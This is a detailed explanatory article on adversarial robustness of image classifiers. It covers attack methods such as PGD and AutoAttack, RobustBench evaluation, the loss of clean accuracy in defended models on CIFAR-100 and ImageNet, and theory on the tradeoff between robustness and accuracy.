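# Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN and GTSRB

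## What do clean and robust accuracy measure, and on which images?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. A deep network can have very high clean accuracy and still be easy to fool. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network misclassified images after a barely perceptible change chosen to maximise its error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

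An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, a pair of panda photographs that look identical to a person. The network labels one of them "panda" and the other something else.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share labeled correctly without an attack, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Neither number means much by itself. On a set with ten equally common classes, a program that answers "cat" to every picture has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy, because no attack can change its answer. On the same images, an ordinary undefended network may have clean accuracy above 95% and robust accuracy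 close to zero under a strong attack.

### What the attacker may change

The threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid images whose distance from the original is at most epsilon. Two common distances are L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change. Digital images store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

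L∞ and L2 limits are not interchangeable. The usual L2 limit on small images is 0.5, but changing each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. Robust accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the distance measure and epsilon. Most published tests assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole network, including every weight.

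Researchers pick epsilon so that the original label should stay correct after any allowed change, but at 8/255 this is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed participants adversarial images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Human accuracy on such images would then level off near 90%, so the sensible ceiling for a network on that test is 90% rather than 100%.

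*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack at 8/255 would seldom succeed in practice because it alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. The concern about realism is fair, but the standard attack doesn't try to evade detectors, so a high detection rate against it is weak evidence about an attacker who does.

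### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why moving each pixel value by even 3% can matter, using a simple classifier that multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results into a score.

Take a 32×32 colour image, scale its 3,072 values to run from 0 to 1, and let every weight be 0.01. The attacker raises every value by 8/255. The score then moves by

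$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96,$$

though no pixel changes visibly. If the original score lay 0.5 above the threshold between two classes, the label can flip. Real weights have mixed signs, which does not help the defender: the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. In general the score shifts by epsilon times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so the damage grows with the size of the image while the largest change to any pixel stays fixed.

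Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the deliberate one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise also gave little protection. On handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adding random noise to the training images left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

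Bochkanov (2020), in *On Sparse Connectivity, Adversarial Robustness, and a Novel Model of the Artificial Neuron*, uses the same arithmetic to argue against neurons that sum their inputs, since a change of 0.01 in each of 1,024 grey pixels can add up to 10.24.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues held that these networks are almost linear near a given image, and their one-step attack, which relies on this, works well. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped the regions where real networks are exactly linear and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions. It also found that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum therefore shows that many small changes are enough to change a score greatly, but it does not fully explain what happens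 inside a deep network.

### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training makes the loss small on attacked versions of the training images instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

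$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to the image. The defender chooses weights that minimize the average of this loss over the data, which is the outer minimum.

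Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs towards higher loss. One update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection, which returns the result to the allowed set. Following a single pixel value through one update makes this concrete. Suppose its original level is 120, with an epsilon of 8 levels and steps of 2, so that it may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

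1. The attack begins at a random point within the allowed set. Say this value starts at 127.
2. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, gives the gradient: how the loss responds to a small rise in each of the 3,072 values. For this one the gradient is positive, so a brighter value means a higher loss.
3. The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves the value up by 2 levels, to 129. Using the sign gives every value with a non-zero gradient a full step, however small that gradient is.
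4. The projection finds 129 outside the allowed range and sets it back to 128. A value that began at 252 would stop at 255, the top of the scale, and not at 260.

The next update starts from the new image with a fresh gradient. The sign for this value may now differ because the other 3,071 values have also changed. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps in training, which can move a value across 14 of the 16 levels open to it. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single step of size epsilon from the original image. It takes less computation, but a network trained against it at large epsilon overfits to the narrow set of examples it produces and has no real resistance to PGD.

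Mądry and colleagues tested whether an approximate attacker can stand in for the worst one by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended in many different places with very similar losses, and they found no outlier with a much higher loss. This is good evidence that gradient-based search will rarely find a far stronger change to the image, though it does not prove that none exists.

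Their result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows how adversarial training trades clean accuracy for robustness. The undefended network had 95.2% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained one had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. The accuracy gap is a defended model's clean accuracy minus that of an undefended reference model, here about −8 points.

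*Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still presents the same min-max objective as the common formulation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, a variant that adds a weighted penalty for changes in the model's prediction under attack. They estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

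### How to test a defence

Measuring true robust accuracy would require checking every allowed change to every image, which is computationally infeasible. An attack gives only an upper bound. If it fails on an image, either the classifier is robust there or the attack was too weak, and the score is the same in both cases. Many early defences scored well because they made PGD fail without making the network any harder to fool.

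Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to PGD. A fixed step size often suits one network and not another. Also, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers.

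They therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice epsilon and halves them when progress stalls, then resumes from the best image found so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR replaces cross-entropy with a ratio. The numerator is the correct class's lead over a chosen wrong class, and the denominator is also a difference between class scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
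- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class, again with nine candidates, and succeeds if that change fits within epsilon.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed to fool the model, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, which measured 89.5% under APGD-CE alone but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR.

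Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Accuracy fell far less with adversarial training. For example, the network released by Mądry and colleagues dropped from a published 47.0% to 44.0%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, admit only classifiers on which such a test is likely to be reliable, and exclude three designs:

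- Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, for instance because they round the input to a few coarse levels. Gradient attacks get no signal from them, and attacks without gradients are generally weaker.
- Classifiers with a random component. Their answer to the same image can vary from run to run, which blurs the definition of robust accuracy and makes gradient estimates noisy.
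- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Computing gradients through that loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These designs often hinder the robustness test without removing the weakness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have a drawback, since randomness can bring real robustness and a leaderboard without it is biased towards deterministic networks. They preferred a reliable ranking of fewer defences to an unreliable ranking of all of them, and promised to relax the rules if dependable tests appear.

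AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy even within these rules. It gave 18.5% for one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced that to 7.4%. The software now prints a warning when Square Attack improves noticeably on the gradient attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, which can change the ranking. On the CIFAR-100 list that RobustBench showed in April 2026, the MeanSparse model had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.78%, but its lowest demonstrated accuracy, 42.25%, put it second.

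### The five sets of images

CIFAR-10 is the reference point for this field, and researchers test most methods on it first. It holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Many of these classes are closely related, such as beaver, otter and seal, or maple, oak and willow.

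The version of ImageNet used here has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs of varying size, which are usually cropped to 224×224 pixels before they enter the network. Each crop has about 150,000 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. The usual epsilon is 4/255, half the usual value for CIFAR.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. Stanford University's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits, plus 531,131 somewhat easier ones that researchers may add to the training set. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of signs, photographed at different distances and in different light and weather, some partly hidden. The classes vary in size, and the dataset contains repeated frames of the same physical sign. RobustBench has no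 leaderboard for SVHN or GTSRB, so researchers choose the epsilon and attack for each paper.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Resolution | Usual L-infinity epsilon | Undefended accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 32×32 | 8/255 | 98.9% median, 99.5% best | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 32×32 | 8/255 | 91.0% median, 96.1% best | – |
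| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 on average | varies, usually cropped to 224×224 | 4/255 | 82.6% median, 91.0% best | – |
| SVHN | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,330 on average | 32×32 | 8/255 | about 98% | about 98% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | about 910 on average | varies, often resized to 32×32 | 8/255 | 99.5% to 99.7% | 98.8% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collects published results for ordinary classifiers, is the source of the undefended figures for CIFAR and ImageNet. Strong and heavily pretrained models are common on this leaderboard. A WideResNet-28-10, a mid-sized network that many robustness papers use, reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. A dash in the last column means that the dataset has no standard human score based on one guess per unaltered image. The familiar human result for ImageNet allows five guesses.

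The human comparison for GTSRB is unusually direct because the organisers tested people on the benchmark itself. In the results table of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, people score 98.84%, a committee of convolutional networks 99.46% and a later single network 99.71%. *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (LeCun, 2011) reports that a network working from 32×32 images beat people by 98.97% to 98.81% in the competition's first phase, but the Bochum table lists a multi-scale network from the same line of work at 98.31%, below the human score. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) point out in *Man vs. Computer* that people do well here because traffic signs are designed to be easy to read.

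Undefended networks find SVHN and GTSRB easier than CIFAR-100. They reach about 98% on SVHN and 99.5% on GTSRB, compared with 80.75% for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-100 and 96.1% for the best CIFAR-100 result in Bunzel's collection. Stanford's page still calls house numbers an "unsolved" problem, which was reasonable in 2011 but is long out of date. All of these scores were measured without an attacker. Clean accuracy measures how often a network places an image on the correct side of the boundary between two classes. Robust accuracy also depends on how far the image is from that boundary, and a network can label nearly every sign correctly while placing them very close to it.

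## How much clean accuracy do defended models lose on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet?

On unaltered images, defended models are on average about 14 or 15 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of similar design on CIFAR-100, and about 9 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best recent models lose less. Most of the evidence comes from VanillaBench, in which Bunzel compares 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended networks. His published average loss for CIFAR-100 is higher, at 17.5 points, but part of it comes from a mistaken reference figure.

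Papers on new defences usually compare the new model's clean and robust accuracy only with those of earlier defended models, so readers can rarely work out how much clean accuracy the defence lost. Bunzel points out that a defended model with 84% clean accuracy might have lost 2 percentage points or 10, and that the difference would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to use it.

### Choosing the undefended reference

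The accuracy gap depends on which undefended model serves as the reference, and Bunzel tries several options. Three come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best accuracy on the dataset, the median, and the median of the top ten. Another is the best accuracy reported by the year the defended model appeared. The last is the accuracy of the same network architecture after ordinary training.

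The architecture-matched reference gives the closest estimate of how much accuracy the defence itself removes. For example, one defended WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width, has 72.58% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. That is 23.5 points below the best undefended score in VanillaBench, 96.08%, but only 8.2 points below an undefended WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 80.75%. The other 15.3 points come from comparing an older, mid-sized network with a much stronger one.

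Matching by year does little to fix this, because the best undefended scores date from 2019 and 2020 for CIFAR and from 2022 for ImageNet, so most defended models are still compared with the same reference. The median has a different weakness. The ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that were given only one or a few examples of each class.

Bunzel also computes the summary figures without entries that used extra training data, which should give a fairer comparison, but the best scores stay the same on all three datasets. The top ImageNet entry, at 91.0%, is CoCa, a model that learns from images paired with text. ImageNet's training set has labels but no captions, so CoCa must have used outside data, and the filter should have removed it. Bunzel warns that the filter relies on a Papers with Code flag that may be unreliable. The "no extra data" best is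 no fairer than the ordinary one, at least on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 listed models used no additional data.

The table gives the average loss in percentage points under each of the main references.

| Dataset and epsilon | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
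| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

### One architecture over five years

The WideResNet-28-10 in the example comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images. The defended network labels 7,258 of them correctly and the undefended one 8,075:

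$$72.58 - 80.75 = -8.17.$$

The number of mistakes rises 42%, from 1,925 to 2,742, but the defended network still labels 38.77% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 scores 0.00% under the same attack.

The RobustBench tables of Croce and colleagues list five defended CIFAR-100 models with this exact architecture, from different years. The losses below are each model's clean accuracy minus 80.75%.

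| Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.23% | 28.42% | 21.5 |
| 2021 | 62.41% | 32.06% | 18.3 |
| 2022 | 63.66% | 31.08% | 17.1 |
| 2023 | 72.58% | 38.77% | 8.2 |
| 2024 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 6.9 |

The loss in clean accuracy fell by two thirds while robust accuracy rose by almost 11 points. An average over all years is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from a defence chosen today.

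The comparison somewhat understates how much accuracy the newer models lose. The 2023 network trained on 50 million artificially generated images as well as the 50,000 real photographs, while the undefended reference trained only on the real ones. An undefended network with the same additional images would probably score above 80.75%, which would make the loss larger than 8.2 points. The two models have the same architecture, but they also differ in length of training.

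The same pair of architectures gives a cleaner comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the averages do. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 defended with the 2023 method has 92.44% clean accuracy, 3.6 points below the undefended model's 96.0%. The loss on CIFAR-100 is more than twice as large. But the error rate rises by a smaller proportion on CIFAR-100, 42% compared with 89% on CIFAR-10, because the undefended model already makes more errors there.

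### A wrong reference on CIFAR-100

Bunzel found undefended results with exactly the same architecture for only 90 of the 186 models. For another 94 he used a proxy, a related architecture with a published accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 28 of the 38 references are proxies. The ten models with exact matches are five WideResNet-28-10s and five small 18-layer networks, and they lose an average of 14.0 points of clean accuracy.

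One proxy accounts for most of the difference between 14.0 and the headline figure of 17.5. The most robust CIFAR-100 model in VanillaBench is a WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy. Bunzel puts its clean accuracy 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%. But this is the accuracy he gives for the proxy network, a WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. The largest matched loss he reports for CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, fits the same mistake, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy, which is 34.48 points below 95.34%.

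Nine of the 38 models contain a WideResNet-70-16, and the reference accuracy may be wrong for all nine. Replacing it with 80.75%, the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10, lowers the average loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points, the same as for the exact matches. Three of the nine are mixed classifiers, which combine a defended network with an undefended one, so an ordinary WideResNet is a poor reference for them. Without these three, the average loss is 15.4 points.

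The correction affects the leading model more than the average, cutting its loss from 20.2 points to 5.6. The true loss may be somewhat higher, because a WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than a WideResNet-28-10 and might score higher without a defence. But a loss of 20 points would require an undefended score that only heavily pretrained networks reach on CIFAR-100.

Some captions in the VanillaBench paper also contradict its tables. According to one, no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. The same caption gives the ImageNet reference as 93.58%, which is higher than the best undefended score in the study. The tables are the safer source because their clean accuracies match those on RobustBench.

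### ImageNet, with half the epsilon

The ImageNet average needs only a small correction. Bunzel seems to have counted RobustBench's undefended baseline, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy, among the 30 defended models. The mean clean accuracy of all 30 rows in the RobustBench list, including the baseline, is exactly his 73.12%. The baseline is also the one ImageNet model that appears to beat its matched reference, by 0.39 points. Excluding it raises the average loss from 8.5 to 8.8 points.

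Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet references as exact matches, but seven of the defended models differ from the standard networks he compares them with. Six replace the first layer with a small stack of convolutions, and the seventh is a modified ResNet. For several architectures, he also uses the accuracy from the original training recipe when a newer, better recipe is available. Using the newer one would raise the reference accuracy and increase the measured accuracy loss.

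For a more direct comparison, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained the same networks with and without a defense. They used three sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate). The undefended versions reached clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. RobustBench lists the defended versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, losses of 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points. The paper itself reports a loss of roughly 10 points. The defended networks had modest robust accuracy, between 41.8% and 47.6%, but their losses agree well with the average over all architectures.

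Defended models lose 9 points on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet epsilon is only half as large, so the smaller loss does not mean that ImageNet is easier to defend. The two CIFAR-10 rows in the table of averages show how much the threat model matters on the same images, with an average matched loss of 7.6 points under the L-infinity limit and 3.5 under the weaker L2 limit. That comparison is loose because the models also differ, but an ImageNet defence built for 8/255 would very likely lose more than 9 points.

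Clean accuracy also depends on how much robustness the designer wants, so a small loss is impressive only alongside high robust accuracy. RobustBench lists four defended versions of Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, at the same epsilon. One has 77.76% clean and 51.56% robust accuracy. Another is 1.6 points lower on clean images, at 76.16%, but 4.6 points higher under attack, at 56.16%. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a Swin-B with its software toolkit that is worse on both measures, with 75.05% clean and 47.42% robust accuracy.

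### The best results so far

The newest RobustBench model in Bunzel's study dates from 2024. The most robust ImageNet model he lists, a Swin-L (a larger relative of Swin-B) with MeanSparse, has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. As on CIFAR-100, a stronger attack lowered its robust accuracy, here to 58.92%, and two other Swin-L models rank above it by that measure.

Two published results exceed those in the RobustBench tables. On CIFAR-100, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the highest published accuracy under standard AutoAttack among conventional adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, the leader appears to be a billion-parameter model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), trained on more than a billion captioned web images. The table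 compares both with the leading RobustBench entries, using the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, first on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 42.25% |
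| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Mixed classifier (MixedNUTS) | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (MIMIR), first on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Mixed classifier (MixedNUTS) | 81.48% | 58.50% |

Wu and colleagues set the CIFAR-100 record with 7.2 points more clean accuracy than the RobustBench leader but only 1.4 points more robust accuracy. Their network even beats the undefended WideResNet-28-10 by 1.7 points on unaltered images, but it is a large vision transformer trained on 50 million generated images, so a fair comparison needs an undefended network of the same kind. Its clean accuracy is 8.5 points below the median undefended entry in VanillaBench and 13.6 below the best, though many of those networks had large outside datasets to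 learn from. The clean accuracy lost to this defence will remain unknown until somebody trains the same transformer on the same images without attacks.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, 50.44%, for a network with random elements and no adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averaged the gradient over 20 runs. Averaging reduces the noise that led RobustBench to exclude such models, but does not remove it. A lead of more than 6 points over every conventional network would be a large advance if it held up, but for now the result should not be ranked alongside theirs.

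On ImageNet, by contrast, both robust and clean accuracy rose considerably. The model by Wang and colleagues is 11.3 points more robust than the RobustBench leader and 5.3 points more accurate on clean images, on a test that follows RobustBench's procedure with 5,000 images. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is above the undefended median of 82.6%, so Bunzel's conclusion that no defended ImageNet model exceeds that median no longer holds. CoCa, another large model that learned from images and text, is a better reference than the median, and its clean accuracy is 7.1 points higher. The two models differ in architecture and training data, so this gap is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to the defense.

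Researchers still use these models. The robust image encoders in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) include several networks from the family that Wang and colleagues trained. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four ImageNet classifiers as state of the art, including a Swin-L that RobustBench has listed since 2023. That fairly describes the leaderboard but leaves out the stronger model from Wang and colleagues.

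The results from Reznik and colleagues also give reason for caution about small differences. The Swin-L has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on their sample of 1,000 images, but 78.92% and 59.56% on RobustBench's 5,000. Chance alone can move a robust accuracy measured on 1,000 images by 1.5 points or more in either direction. The first two Swin-L models on RobustBench's ImageNet list are 0.12 points apart, or six images out of 5,000.

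## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Nobody has proved whether a robust classifier of photographs must be less accurate. Theorists have constructed data on which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. Others have shown that a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists for the images in several benchmarks. Both results are correct, because the first concerns every example that a source of data could produce and the second concerns only the images already collected. Today's defended models are less accurate, by 14 points on CIFAR-100 in Bunzel's exact matches. Experiments suggest that limited data and imperfect training cause much of this loss, though some of it may be unavoidable.

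### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for an inherent conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a problem with two classes, in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each example has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

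The first feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging the features cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is therefore centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. No classifier can exceed 95% accuracy here without using the weak features.

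An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can barely alter the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the same change can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly like those of an ordinary example from the other class, and their average gives the right label only 0.1% of the time.

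Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when epsilon is $2\eta$ or more. The proof needs only the attack just described:

1. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose reliable feature is correct, and $B$ its error rate on clean examples whose reliable feature is wrong. The overall clean error is $pA + (1-p)B$, which is at most $\delta$.
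2. The attack reverses the weak features. In a share $p$ of cases the reliable feature is still correct, but the weak ones now point to the other class. Statistically, this is the same as a clean example of the other class with a wrong reliable feature. The classifier follows the reliable feature on such examples with probability $B$. On clean data that was a mistake, but here it is the right answer.
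3. In the remaining share $1-p$, every feature points to the wrong class. The classifier is right only with probability $A$.
4. Robust accuracy is therefore at most $pB + (1-p)A$. Since $p$ is at least one half, this cannot exceed $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

With 10,000 examples and $p$ at 95%, the reliable feature is wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for robustness, all 100 fall among those 500 examples, so the classifier follows the reliable feature in 20% of conflicts. Under attack, 9,500 examples contain a conflict in which the reliable feature is right, and the classifier gets 20% of them, or 1,900, correct. It gets the other 500 examples wrong, so its robust accuracy is 19%.

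At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy, so full robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points in this problem. A better network or unlimited data would not remove the limit, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at several values of epsilon. Clean accuracy was 92.2% without a defence, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. To test whether the loss arose because training included no clean images, they made half of each batch clean at 8/255. This raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. These results fit the theorem, but almost any other explanation of the loss would also predict that it grows with epsilon.

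### Natural error, boundary error and the TRADES loss

An attacked image can end up with the wrong label in two ways. Either the classifier was wrong before the attack, or it was right but the image lay within epsilon of the boundary between two predicted classes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

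Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a conflict, since nothing in it prevents both errors from falling together. It does suggest a way to train, with one term for each kind of error. The TRADES loss is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big],$$

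where $x'$ is any allowed change to the image $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty for the largest difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image, which pushes decision boundaries away from the data. The designer sets the weight $\beta$.

Ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction for the attacked image with the correct label. TRADES compares it with the network's prediction for the clean image, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images. PGD finds $x'$ as before, except that it must start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because at the clean image itself the difference between the two predictions is zero and so is its gradient.

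The weight $\beta$ lets the designer exchange clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange on CIFAR-10 with a small 18-layer network, using 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
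| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

As $\beta$ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, the same overall increase in $\beta$ lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, so the tradeoff depends heavily on the images.

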